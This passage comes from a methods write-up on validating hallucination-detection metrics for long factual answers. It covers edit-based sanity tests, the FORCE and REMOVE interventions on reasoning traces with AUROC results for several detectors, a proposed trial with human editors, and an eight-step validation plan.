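Padding an answer with trivial true claims should not raise its score, so a metric that reports only the share of true claims would fail this test. A hedging test should add hedges to true claims as well as false ones, because a metric that rewards every added "probably" would pass a test that hedged only false claims.

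Reordering sentences is a fair test only if each one keeps its meaning. If "she" no longer refers to Brandvik, the edit has changed the claim. Once the pronouns are fixed, any change in the labels is a fault in the metric. Detector scores may shift a little, because some detectors score each word based on the words before it, but a large shift would suggest that a detector has learned that errors tend to come late in an answer.

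About 200 edits of each kind would be enough for a useful estimate. If the metric responded correctly to 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, as long as each edit was to a different answer. A metric that passes may still miss errors that models make on their own. Failing is more informative, because a metric that misses obvious planted errors is unlikely to do well on harder ones.

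### FORCE and REMOVE

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. It uses interventions to check whether the detectors respond to the reasoning or just to the final answer.

The FORCE test replaces every final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The REMOVE test deletes the steps that state the answer. Each trace keeps its original label, so a detector that assesses the reasoning should still separate good traces from bad ones.

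Many detectors did not, including RACE, which checks the consistency of reasoning across samples. With Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC on an object-tracking task was 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE. On difficult science questions with the same model, it was 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. A score of 0.24 is much worse than chance and means that RACE mostly rated good traces as more suspect than bad ones.

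Some of the other results follow from how the tests work. A detector that counts how often the final answers match must score 0.50 under FORCE, because all the answers are then identical. This only confirms that it relies on the answers, which was already known. TRACT, the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues propose, often had the same AUROC in both tests, but it is designed to ignore answer announcements. A detector can also be stable without being accurate, as on the object-tracking task with Amazon's Nova Pro, where TRACT scored 0.45, worse than chance, in both tests.

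The tests used problems with a single correct answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe FORCE and REMOVE as necessary checks that cannot prove a detector follows the logic, and they say that open-ended writing would need different interventions. Long factual answers usually have no final answer to replace. TRACT would also be a questionable choice for such answers, because it treats increasing hedging as a sign of error, whereas a hedge in a biography may be what the model should write.

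A similar test for factual prose would correct one false claim and score the others again. Their labels should not change. A detector's scores for them might reasonably fall a little, because errors cluster, but it should still rank the remaining false claims above the true ones. If it no longer does, it was probably reacting to one conspicuous error.

### Predicting what readers do

The studies above compare metrics with labels or with other metrics, but they do not show whether a detector with a better score helps users. Suppose a set of answers contains 20 errors, an editor finds 12 unaided, and a detector flags 12. Together they could find anywhere from 12 to 20, depending on how many of the same errors they both catch, which AUROC does not measure.

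A trial could measure whether a detector's highlights help editors correct long answers. Editors would check answers with the detector's highlights, the same number of random highlights, or no highlights. The random highlights matter because any marking might make people read more carefully. Researchers would record the errors that remain, the true claims wrongly deleted, and the time editors take. They should assign the conditions at random and allow for differences between editors as well as between answers.

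Showing that the benchmark predicts these outcomes is harder than showing that one detector helps, because researchers would need to test several detectors and see whether those with higher scores lead to fewer missed errors. With five detectors, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. A trial of that size could still reveal an obvious failure, such as the top-ranked detector helping no more than random highlights.

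### A validation plan

The checks that take the least work should come first, because they can make the later ones unnecessary. The metric's developers should set the passing thresholds before seeing any results.

1. **State the use.** Write down who will use the scores, for what decision, and on what kind of answers.
2. **Check coverage.** Ask experts who did not build the benchmark which kinds of claim or error are missing. Add them, or narrow the stated use.
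3. **Repeat the scoring.** Run the whole process twice and then with a different judge. If the claims or labels change too much, fix them before continuing.
4. **Run the edits.** Stop the release if inserted false claims do not affect the score more reliably than harmless paraphrases do.
5. **Compare the labels with expert judgement.** Use a random sample of whole answers, and have the experts work without seeing the existing labels. Correcting for a judge's known error rates can repair an overall percentage, but not the individual labels.
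6. **Rank the detectors with both sets of labels.** Include simple baselines based on length and position. Stop the release if the ranking changes by more than sampling error can explain, because the benchmark would then recommend the wrong detectors. If the sample is too small to tell, label more answers first.
7. **Compare with other measures.** Look for stronger agreement with tests of long factual answers than with tests of other abilities. A surprising result here calls for investigation, since the other benchmark may be the faulty one.
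8. **Test the scores with readers.** This can follow the release, as long as the makers do not claim in the meantime that a higher score means fewer missed errors or less checking time.
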